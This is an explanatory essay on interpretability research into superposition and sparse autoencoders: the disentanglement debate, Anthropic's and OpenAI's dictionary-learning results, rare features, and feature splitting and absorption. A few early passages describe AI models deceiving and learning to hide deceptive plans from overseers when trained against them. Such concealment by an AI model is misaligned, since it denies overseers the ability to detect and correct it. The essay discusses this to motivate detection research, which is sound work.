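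Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, defended interpretability on more practical grounds, as a way to create new options for other safety techniques. For example, if two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, each might be able to inspect the other's internal workings and challenge its reasoning. If a model did something alarming, researchers might be able to find out whether it had been deceptive or made a mistake.

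Shah agreed with Casper that more researchers should try their methods on practical tasks, because people who don't really understand a model will fail at them. But he had some sympathy for colleagues who argued that the best work for a practical task may not be the best work on fundamental problems such as superposition. This is probably the strongest reply to the complaint about tools, since it explains why a sensible researcher might put off building them. It also makes the programme harder to judge in the meantime, because a lack of useful tools no longer counts as evidence against it.

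Another commenter agreed with Ngo that Segerie should have allowed for benefits nobody can foresee, and thought that deception would be even harder to detect with methods that don't look inside a model. A model doesn't have to write its deceptive plans in a form people can read, and if trainers punish it for doing so, it may learn to hide them better. This supports looking inside models more than it supports solving superposition in particular, since a partial tool might also catch what tests miss.

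Nanda wrote the list of theories that prompted Segerie's post, and he gave Segerie feedback on the post. In December 2023, he and three others discussed the broader question in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. One sceptic opened the dialogue by saying the recent dictionary-learning results were encouraging, but current work still explained too little of models' performance. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models fully and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many.

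Segerie, by contrast, wrote in his review that he had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because sparse autoencoders, the networks researchers now use for dictionary learning, worked better than he had expected. He still had serious doubts about using them to show that a model is safe.

### Is superposition just a new name for disentanglement?

Casper also accused AI safety researchers of studying an old problem under new names. Machine learning researchers had worked for years on disentanglement, which means getting a network to represent each independent property of its data separately. In a disentangled model of faces, for example, one number might control the lighting and another the angle of the head. Casper thought work on polysemanticity and superposition was very similar and partly redundant.

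A commenter replied that approaching an old idea from a new angle can be productive. Casper agreed in general but not in this case. The difference in terminology had confused him, and he believed it had cut the two groups off from each other. He also said that the disentanglement researchers had produced valuable methods for making networks interpretable by design, while the safety researchers had not. He thought Olah's early papers had started a whole line of research that duplicated other people's work, and this concerned him more than the missing citations. Another reader agreed and suggested that something similar had happened with causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network, which resembled work by Geiger, Icard and Potts.

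Elhage and colleagues discussed disentanglement in the related-work section of "Toy Models" several months before Casper made the charge. They pointed out that disentanglement research usually deals with layers whose axes are arbitrary, and tries to make each axis stand for one property. In a layer of neurons, the axes are already meaningful, and many neurons respond cleanly to one feature. Superposition is a hypothesis about why the others don't.

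"Toy Models of Superposition" also noted that disentanglement research often assumes a small number of important properties, whereas superposition concerns a large number of rare ones that matter only in combination. It suggested that superposition might be part of the reason disentanglement is so difficult. Many image-generating models assume that their internal values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A single rare feature looks nothing like a bell curve because it is almost always zero, but a sum of many rare features does look like one.

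Excess kurtosis, a standard measure that is zero for a normal distribution, shows how strong this effect is. For example, a feature that is zero 99 per cent of the time and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1 has an excess kurtosis of 97. The sum of 1,000 independent features of this kind has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.1. Mixing features would therefore help a model that has to produce normal distributions.

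Elhage and colleagues have the stronger argument about the concepts, because superposition is a more specific claim than entanglement and calls for a different remedy. Rotating a layer's axes can separate features that merely fail to line up with its neurons, but it can't separate features in superposition, because there are more of them than axes.

Casper has a stronger case about polysemantic neurons and about whether AI safety researchers and disentanglement researchers learned from each other. A careful paragraph on related work doesn't show that they did. Both groups wanted networks in which each unit has a single meaning. The softmax linear unit was an attempt to train such a network, so its aim was close to that of disentanglement. Dictionary learning, the remedy Anthropic later pursued, was also an established technique from outside AI safety, but unlike most work on disentanglement,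 it had always allowed for more directions than dimensions.

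## Dictionary learning and the claim that only engineering remained

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to solve superposition: train models without it, find the directions of an ordinary model's features after training, or combine the two, for instance by training a model with a little less superposition to make its features easier to find. Anthropic's researchers explored all three. By October 2023 they had settled on finding the directions after training, and Anthropic thought the main obstacle left was engineering.

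### Why Anthropic gave up on preventing superposition

Superposition is easy to prevent in the toy networks. Penalizing the hidden activations during training makes the network drop its less important features instead of representing them in superposition. This would greatly hurt a language model's performance, because many of its features are very rare and superposition gives it room for them. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a different design might reduce this loss. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks on each input, so it can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, and its features have less need to share neurons.

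Even a poor model without superposition would have been useful for research, because researchers could have identified the features from its neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reported that Anthropic had tried this approach by training networks to keep most of their neurons inactive. In the extreme case, only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition. The neurons were still polysemantic, so the approach failed even for research.

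A polysemantic neuron can give better predictions than a monosemantic one even when nothing is in superposition. Suppose each text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each always followed by its own word, and the network has one neuron, which is either on or off. Language models are trained to minimize a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the word that came next. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two words, and its average loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

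Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would make language models fully monosemantic. Neurons remained unreadable even after the team had removed superposition, which also counts against the idea that unreadable neurons have a single cause. The conclusion weakened the safety argument too, because only a network without superposition would have let researchers list features that had never fired.

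Searching for the directions after training doesn't change the model, so its performance doesn't suffer. It also avoids the problem in the example, because researchers can train the dictionary to minimize squared error, which doesn't favour polysemantic units in the same way.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Dictionary learning means finding a set of directions such that each activation vector is a sum of only a few of them. There are many established methods, and nearly all the work of 2022 and 2023 used one of the simplest, the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. A sparse autoencoder has a single hidden layer, usually wider than the input, and only a few of its hidden units, called latents, should be active at a time.

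In Bricken and colleagues' version, the autoencoder takes an activation vector *x* from the language model and computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*_d) + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts from *x* a fixed vector *b*_d, which represents a typical activation vector. For each latent, it then takes the dot product of the result with that latent's row of weights in *W*ₑ, adds a constant and sets negative values to zero. The list *f* contains the resulting activations. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's direction, which is a column of *W*_d, by that latent's activation, adds up the results and adds *b*_d back to give *x̂*, the reconstruction of *x*.

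Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the average of

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by λ, a number that the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, a hidden layer at least as wide as the input could just copy the input. The penalty grows with every activation, so the autoencoder learns directions that let it reconstruct each vector from few active latents. The columns of *W*_d must have length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

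After training, the columns of *W*_d are the dictionary. The 2023 papers call the latents "features", but the experiments still had to show whether a latent matches anything the language model uses.

An invented example with three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows how the method works and when it fails. The dot product of any two is −½. Suppose the autoencoder has already found these directions, uses them both to encode and to decode, and has no bias terms.

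If only the second feature is active, with strength 0.8, then *x* = 0.8*d*₂. The dot products of *x* with the three directions are −0.4, 0.8 and −0.4. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the latents are (0, 0.8, 0), and the decoder returns 0.8*d*₂. The autoencoder has recovered all three feature values exactly from a two-dimensional vector.

If the first and second features are both active at 0.8, they interfere with each other. The first two dot products are each 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the third is −0.8, so the latents are (0.4, 0.4, 0). The autoencoder has found the right features at half their strength, and the reconstruction is half as long as the original. If all three features are active at 0.8, they cancel out and the vector is zero, so no method could tell from it that any feature was active.

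The autoencoder therefore depends on sparsity. If each of the three features is active 1 per cent of the time, only about 1 per cent of inputs with any active feature have at least two. If each is active half the time, half of all inputs have at least two.

A step-by-step search would do better in the case with two active features. If strengths can't be negative, it would find (0.8, 0.8, 0), which has the lowest sparsity penalty of the combinations that produce the vector exactly. Bricken and colleagues decided against such searches, partly because a sparse autoencoder can handle far more data. They also worried that a search might be "too strong" and recover features that the language model itself couldn't access. Each layer of the model, much like the encoder, has only weights and a simple activation function to extract features from the previous layer.

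The penalty is meant to keep the number of active latents small, but it also makes the active ones too weak. With a single active feature of strength 0.8, the loss is (0.8 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 0.8 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the best possible autoencoder gives 0.7 instead of 0.8.

### The first trials

In December 2022, three months after the toy-model paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, the first trial of the method as a response to that paper. They described their results as preliminary. They generated artificial activation vectors from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained autoencoders to reconstruct the vectors. They had thought the autoencoders might well settle on other directions that also gave good reconstructions,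 and were slightly surprised when the autoencoders found the true ones.

The recovery was almost complete when the dictionary had one to eight times as many latents as there were true directions. It also required a suitable λ, but the largest suitable value was nearly ten times the smallest. Other researchers later repeated this part of the work, as *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reported in June 2023.

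Real networks were harder because nobody knew the true directions to check the result against. The Conjecture team looked for two indirect signs of success that had worked on the artificial data. The first was that some latents stop firing altogether when a dictionary is too large. The second was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, on the theory that only one set of directions is correct and dictionaries that miss it are unlikely to agree. When the team tried the method on a small six-layer language model, no latents stopped firing even in the largest dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions.

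They took this as very weak evidence that a model whose residual stream had 256 dimensions might hold more than 100,000 features. If so, extracting the features of a large model could cost more than training it. This made them more interested in building models without superposition, the approach that Anthropic was about to abandon. In a later comment on the report, Sharkey suspected that the autoencoders hadn't trained for long enough, and regretted publishing the figure because many people had read too much into it.

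Anthropic's own first attempts were also inconclusive. *Circuits Updates — May 2023* reported that these experiments had convinced the team that addressing superposition would take a large, systematic effort. Some of the directions the team found suggested simple hypotheses about what they represented, but nothing showed that they were the "fundamental truth" about a model rather than a convenient view that revealed some features and hid others. Sparse autoencoders were also more fragile to train than other dictionary-learning methods.

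The team also had no way to decide how many latents a dictionary should have. A dictionary with too few would miss features or merge them, and one with too many might split one feature into several. Anthropic proposed to solve both this problem and the lack of a definition of a feature by defining features as the simplest description of the activations. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but it may describe each vector with fewer active latents, so the total information should be lowest at some intermediate size. On artificial data, it was lowest at the true number of features. The team wrote that the same pattern in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find.

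Bricken and colleagues had hoped that total information would provide an objective test of whether a dictionary's features were real. In October 2023, they reported that it generally didn't match how interpretable a dictionary seemed, and that they had seen no convincing sign that the idea worked on real data. They had to rely instead on inspection, reconstruction error and statistics on how often latents fired.

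In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published the first detailed results on models with several layers, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They worked with two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and mainly studied the residual stream, the vector that carries information between layers. To score a latent, they gave GPT-4 passages where the latent was active and asked it for a description. A second model then used the description to predict the latent's activation in other passages, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

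By this measure, the latents were more interpretable than the residual stream's axes, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. Their absolute scores were not high, however. The first five latents in one dictionary, for example, scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The advantage also shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last. Cunningham and colleagues thought the scoring method might partly explain this, since a latent close to the output may be easier to describe by its effect on the next word than by the text that activates it.

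They also tested the latents on the task of choosing between two names, which Wang and colleagues had traced in GPT-2 small. They ran the model on a sentence with a different name, copied the activations of selected latents into its run on the original sentence, and measured how far the output moved towards the new name. They needed to copy fewer latents to produce a given shift than directions from principal component analysis, a standard method.

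The dictionaries left out a lot, however. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of the smaller model with their reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which is roughly the difference between choosing among 25 equally likely words and choosing among 40. In MLP layers, which had first led researchers to worry about superposition, many latents never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents might be active enough to score, leaving fewer usable latents than neurons.

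The paper's appendices report that dictionaries with fewer latents than the layer has dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones. A high interpretability score is therefore not evidence of superposition, since a method that looks for sparse directions can find readable ones even when it has no room for extra features. The appendices also show that the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy changed smoothly as the researchers varied the penalty, with no sudden bend to suggest a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations. Still, they hoped their method was a step towards "enumerative safety", the plan to make safety claims by listing every feature.

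### The one-layer model

Three weeks later, Bricken and colleagues published a much more detailed study of a much simpler model, with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. Because of the MLP layer, which the team had left out of its 2021 models, this was in some sense "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

The researchers recorded 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP layer and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents. They focused on one with 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons. Of these, 168 never fired on 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and seemed to be a by-product of training, which left 3,636 latents.

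The researchers studied four latents closely, choosing ones whose meaning a computer could check. One responds to Arabic script, and the others to Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the model's training text but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the Arabic latent. That share rises to 98 per cent when the latent fires strongly and falls to 25 per cent when it barely fires. The researchers weren't certain what the weak activations meant, but they thought strong ones mattered more, because in this model a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation.

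No neuron resembles this latent. Its direction has a substantial weight on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of languages other than English, of which Arabic is a tiny part. Someone examining the neurons one at a time would hardly have noticed that the model represents Arabic script. The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of arrangement, because a text is seldom in two languages at once, so features for different languages can share neurons with little interference.

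### Do the latents do anything?

An autoencoder is trained only on the language model's activations, which also reflect patterns in the text. It might therefore learn directions that describe the text well but play no part in what the model does. Bricken and colleagues tested this by examining the latents' downstream effects, because the autoencoder had no information about those effects during training.

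First they calculated which tokens each latent makes more likely. The Arabic latent favours pieces of Arabic characters, and the DNA latent favours combinations such as AGT and GCC. Then they switched off the Arabic latent while the model was reading Arabic text, and its predictions of the Arabic characters got worse. Finally, they fixed individual latents at a high value while the model was writing. For example, they gave the model the numbers from one to ten to continue and held the Arabic latent at its highest observed value. In these tests, the model's text matched their interpretation of the latent.

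This is the best evidence in the paper, because a latent that merely described the text would not be expected to affect the output in a way that matches its description. But the researchers acknowledged that they cherry-picked the four latents for being easy to test.

To assess typical latents, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated randomly chosen latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He tried to form a hypothesis about each and scored how well it fitted, out of 14. He scored 412 sets of examples for 162 latents and neurons. Unlike in the study of softmax linear units, the examples covered the whole range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, which means he couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

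That is a very large gap, although it comes from a single rater who belonged to the team. An automated test also favoured the latents. The language model Claude wrote a description of each latent or neuron, then used only that description to judge which tokens the latent or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

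The team also repeated the procedure on a model with randomly shuffled weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so any interpretable latents must come from the text or from the method. Many latents in the shuffled model responded to one particular token wherever it appeared. The rest fired on odd collections of tokens that the researchers could not sensibly describe. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

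But when Claude scored the latents by predicting their activations, the shuffled model had a higher median score than the trained one. Latents that respond to a single token raised the median because they are trivial to describe. The human rating, which also took account of a latent's effect on the output, was still higher for the trained model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found broadly similar scores on measures of autoencoder quality for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. A good automated score is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned. Tests of latents' effects are less prone to this problem, since Claude predicted those effects no better than chance for the shuffled model.

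### Agreement and splitting

If dictionary learning finds something real, it should find similar things in similar models. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer that differed from the first only in its random starting point, and built a dictionary for it too. They matched each latent in the first dictionary with the latent in the second whose activations correlated best with it across about 41 million tokens. The Arabic latents had a correlation of 0.91. The median for all latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

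This makes it unlikely that the latents are accidents of a single training run. It is a mild test, however, because the two models had the same design and training text. The researchers called it the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. They also pointed to similar features that other groups had found in other models, such as one for French text, but didn't measure how common such matches were.

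The dictionary's contents depended heavily on its size. With 512 latents, one responded to base64. With 4,096, three did, one firing mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded more strongly to base64 strings that decode into readable text. With 16,384 latents, many more responded to base64. Similarly, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing was replaced by separate ones for "the" in machine learning, abstract algebra and other subjects. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts.

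Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. They suggested that a model has some ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with one broad latent. Researchers could then choose how much detail to look at, and the exact number of latents would matter less than the team had thought in May. But they also considered that some features might form continuous families. In that case, a larger dictionary would keep dividing them into finer pieces, and there might be no definite number of features.

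Feature splitting is a minor problem, and perhaps even a help, for someone who wants to understand a model, but it is more serious for someone who wants to list every feature. A broad latent can hide a distinction that matters. For example, the single base64 latent did not separate strings that encode readable text from other base64 strings, and nothing in the small dictionary would have shown that this distinction was missing.

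Splitting also showed that related features in the language model had similar directions, whereas in most of the toy models features spread out evenly to interfere as little as possible. Bricken and colleagues thought this was mainly because related features have similar effects. For instance, the letters and digits of base64 predict nearly the same next tokens, so partly mistaking one for the other does little harm. The researchers said the experiments had made them more confident that some version of the superposition hypothesis was true, though that version now differed somewhat from the 2022 one.

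### How much of the layer the dictionary explained

The team replaced the MLP layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much the language model's loss rose. The increase was 21 per cent of the increase caused by switching the layer off, so the dictionary recovered 79 per cent of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5 per cent.

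These figures are less impressive than they sound. A model performs especially badly when it has just lost its only MLP layer, so almost any replacement looks good by comparison. The researchers considered the percentage an overestimate, and they mentioned in an appendix that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer could reach similarly high percentages. They also expected a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would take more latents than the last.

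That last point matters most for safety, because the loss is an average over ordinary text, and a feature active once in a hundred million tokens contributes almost nothing to it. A dictionary could recover 99.9 per cent of the loss and still lack every feature an auditor is looking for. In the one-layer model, researchers kept finding rarer latents as they made the dictionaries larger, which suggested to them that they hadn't found them all.

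### "Engineering rather than science"

In the blog post announcing the paper, Anthropic wrote that, for the first time, "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". Bricken and colleagues were more careful in the paper itself. They wrote that much of the mechanistic interpretability agenda now seemed to depend on solving a difficult engineering and scaling problem, and that the leading AI companies were good at such problems.

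A lot of engineering did remain. If a large model has an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and the dictionary needs 100 times as many latents, the encoder and decoder each need 10 billion weights for that layer alone. Learning rare features also requires huge amounts of text. The team thought that training the autoencoder could cost more than training the model, as the Conjecture researchers had feared.

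The experiment supported part of the claim. It gave the first convincing evidence that dictionary learning could extract readable, causally relevant units from an MLP layer whose neurons could not be interpreted. This made it reasonable to expect that more data and larger dictionaries would produce more such units, at least in similar models. Researchers later extracted interpretable latents from much larger models.

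But several of the open problems listed in the paper look more like scientific problems than engineering ones, and more computing power wouldn't solve them. The team had no reliable way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one and said it was to some extent "wandering in the dark". It didn't know how the number of latents or the amount of data would have to grow with the model. It suspected that attention layers also have a form of superposition, and had no clear example of a method that undoes it. Even if sparse autoencoders solved superposition completely, the team saw at least one other fundamental barrier, the difficulty of turning facts about millions of features into an understanding of the whole model.

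The claim also depended on the untested assumption that results from a one-layer model would hold in deeper ones. In a one-layer model, the latents act almost directly on the output and their effects add up, which made the causal tests easy to carry out and interpret. This structure also made the model more likely to represent things as directions, and the researchers acknowledged that their results might therefore be less likely to generalize. In a deep model, a latent in an early layer affects the output through many later layers, each with its own activation functions, so understanding the latent requires tracing what those layers do with it.

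One reader of the paper raised a related problem on the forum LessWrong, pointing out that superposition helped in the toy models because a ReLU came afterwards and removed the interference. In the one-layer model, no ReLU follows the MLP neurons. The reader later concluded that the softmax that turns the model's final scores into probabilities could remove the interference instead. That is plausible, but it would make this layer unusual, since most MLP layers in a deep model feed into further layers.

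Another reader suggested that the latents might be directions in which the model adjusts its predictions. A latent that detects "the" in materials science seems strangely specific. It makes more sense as a way to raise the probability of words like "magnetic" and "scattering", which is useful after "the" in such papers. Bricken and colleagues had already noted that every latent in their model could be read either as a detector or as an adjustment to predictions. In the middle of a deep network, however, the second reading must stop working at some point, because the layer's output is mostly used by other layers.

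In October 2023, the evidence from deeper models was mixed. The team cited Cunningham and colleagues, who had found interpretable directions in models with several layers, but mainly in the residual stream. Their method had almost no advantage over older ones in the last layer, and it worked poorly on MLP layers beyond the first few. The detailed evidence about MLP layers came from a model with only one such layer.

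No one had used the latents to read a circuit in the 2020 sense, with features in one layer feeding into features in the next. Cunningham and colleagues had made a start by switching off latents in one layer and seeing which latents in the next layer changed. In the one-layer model, latents could influence each other only through the text. For example, a latent for capital letters in variable names makes an underscore more likely, and when the model writes the underscore, a second latent fires and makes more capitals likely. Bricken and colleagues found several such loops but pointed out that they weren't circuits in the usual sense.

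### How others received it

Neel Nanda, by then outside Anthropic, repeated the main experiment on another one-layer model, and the paper appeared with his comments. He found that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable, but that more than half of all the latents hardly ever fired and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction. The same direction appeared when he retrained from different random starting points, so it seemed to be a property of the model, but he couldn't work out what it meant.

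Segerie later changed his mind about sparse autoencoders but not about safety claims based on them, which seems a fair response to the evidence. The experiments settled his question of whether the method could find readable features at all, but they did little to test his arguments about dangerous combinations of harmless features.

One LessWrong reader praised the progress but argued that sparse autoencoders were trusted because they had worked in tests, rather than because of a detailed argument for why they must work. It would therefore be unclear whether they still worked on each new type of AI system. This is awkward for the safety argument of 2022, which was based on features because testing alone could never cover everything a model might do.

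John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who works on the theory of how minds represent the world, was more sceptical, though he said he hadn't yet studied dictionary learning closely. He allowed that the toy models had partly shown what a network represents, so the method might be basically right. But he questioned how well the toy models generalized and how well dictionary learning captured what they had shown. An intuitive connection between the two wasn't enough for him. He also wanted to know what the features were supposed to correspond to. In the toy models, a feature is a sparse property of the data in a precise sense, and he thought researchers would have to work out carefully which human concepts are sparse in that sense.

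Wentworth added that arbitrary-looking choices in a method's design would be a very bad sign, and the sparse autoencoders of 2023 had quite a few. Bricken and colleagues restarted silent latents at four fixed points during training, with a fifth of the usual encoder weight. They explained most of their adjustments by intuition and anecdotal evidence because they had not tested each one rigorously. The sum of activations in the loss was also a compromise, chosen because it is easy to minimize, and it made the latents activate too weakly. Such choices are common in engineering and do no harm if the goal is to find some interpretable features, but a list of the features that a model really has shouldn't depend on them.

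## What larger dictionaries found and what they missed

When Anthropic announced in October 2023 that the next obstacle was engineering, its best evidence came from a model with a single MLP layer. The claim implied that larger dictionaries, trained on more activations from larger models, would keep finding readable features until few were missing. Anthropic and OpenAI both tested this within about eight months.

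### The dictionaries of 2024

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model that Anthropic had released that March. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features and training took less compute than on an MLP layer. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

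Many latents had a recognizable meaning. One fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. Another fires on the names of functions in computer code that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. The researchers held this latent at five times its highest value while the model processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model output 3, with an explanation that the function returns the sum.

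In the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent of the latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so the autoencoder wasn't just rediscovering neurons. An automated test also rated randomly chosen latents as clearly more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons. Such ratings are weaker evidence for the method than they seemed at the time, because researchers found in 2025 that autoencoders score about as well on randomly initialized transformers. That finding doesn't bear on whether trained networks use superposition. The addition latent is better evidence because it changed the model's answer, though the researchers picked that case by hand.

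The next month, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reported a dictionary of 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They changed the encoder to keep the *k* largest latents and set the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents directly, so the loss no longer needs the sparsity penalty that had made active latents too weak.

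Gao and colleagues also largely solved the problem of latents that never fire. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the latents did not fire over 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. Gao and colleagues cut the share to 7 per cent by initialising the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trained silent latents to model the reconstruction error.

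Both groups found that the autoencoders' loss fell smoothly and predictably as they used more compute. To that extent, the 2023 prediction held. Dictionary learning worked on models that millions of people used, and some of its defects turned out to be ordinary engineering problems.

### The price of rare features

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs, even in their largest dictionary.

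"Scaling Monosemanticity" checked which concepts had their own latent, using 100 to 200 examples from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Concepts whose words occur more often in text were more likely to have one. In each dictionary, the chance passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. With 12 million latents in use, a concept that comes up once in 12 million words has about even odds. For the same odds, a concept that comes up once in a billion words would need a dictionary with about a billion latents in use.

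The computing needed to train an autoencoder rises faster than the number of latents. It is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the amount of training data. If the autoencoder has to see each feature a fixed number of times to learn it, the data must also grow in proportion to the number of latents, so the computing grows with the square of that number. A hundred times as many latents would then take 10,000 times as much computing. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4, with the data rising roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. At that rate the factor would be about 2,000, but they pointed out that the rate can't last, because each latent would eventually have almost no examples to learn from. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

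In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Olah roughly estimated how many features were missing. The largest dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He assumed at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggested that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. He compared the missing features to dark matter because they might be the vast majority of features and yet too rare for anyone to observe.

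Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of a full set of features. Finding every feature in every layer with their method would have taken much more computing than training the model, and they said the field had to find far more efficient algorithms. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggested that a full map of a leading model might take billions or trillions of features.

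These numbers are guesses, and they may be too high, because a model doesn't necessarily have a separate feature for each coffee shop. Templeton and colleagues noted that a model could pick out New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. The list of features would then be shorter, but an auditor would have to know which combinations to look for.

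The superposition hypothesis had always led people to expect a long tail of rare features, so finding one is consistent with the hypothesis. But it is evidence against the claim that only engineering remained. The resources needed to find these features grow so fast that a new algorithm is required, and Olah thought it very uncertain whether an efficient enough one existed.

### Splitting and absorption

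Larger dictionaries also split common features across more latents. Anthropic's smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same feature splitting in their one-layer model. Not all the additional latents came from splitting, since the two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

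Splitting can be harmless if someone finds all the latents involved. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a dictionary in which one latent responds to tokens that begin with a small *l* and another to tokens that begin with a capital *L*. The paper also describes a worse variant, called absorption, in which a latent appears to stand for a general feature but fails to fire in some cases where the feature is present, because a more specific latent fires instead.

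The sparsity penalty causes this whenever one feature implies another. Take the features "starts with S" and "is the word *short*", and suppose their directions *d*₁ and *d*₂ have length one and are at right angles. When the input is "short", both features are active and the activation vector is *d*₁ + *d*₂. A faithful dictionary reconstructs it with two latents at strength 1, at a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary can also contain a latent that points along *d*₁ + *d*₂. That latent alone reconstructs the vector at a strength of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, and the "starts with S" latent ends up inactive on "short".

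Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four features. The first was active 25 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent. When all four features were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the first latent stopped firing when both were present, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of the two features. By the arithmetic above, absorption lowers the average penalty for these two features from 0.30λ to about 0.27λ, so a reduction of about a tenth was enough to produce it.

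They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using dictionaries that Google DeepMind published. For each letter, they trained a linear probe to recognize tokens starting with that letter and found the latent closest to the probe. One such latent seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often a detector is right when it fires with how many cases it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. It fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" fired instead.

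That second latent's direction overlapped with the probe's only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did. But the second latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Switching it off greatly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers removed the small overlap with the probe and repeated the test, the effect was no longer significant.

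Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some they had trained on two other small models. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They thought their figures were probably underestimates, because their measure missed cases in which several latents shared the absorbed feature or the main latent still fired weakly.

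Absorption is easy to overlook because reading the passages where a latent fires shows whether it is specific, but not whether it catches every case. Checking that requires finding the cases independently. Anthropic's interpretability team tried this in July 2024 by having Claude rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to four concepts. The latents didn't match the loose concepts the team had assigned to them, and there was some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic. The method didn't find enough text about the Golden Gate Bridge to test the latent for it. An auditor would be worse off with a deception latent that doesn't fire on some kinds of deception than with no deception latent.

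The linear probes identified first letters better than the latents in any of these dictionaries, so information about first letters can be read from directions in the model. Absorption is therefore a fault of the autoencoder and isn't evidence against superposition.

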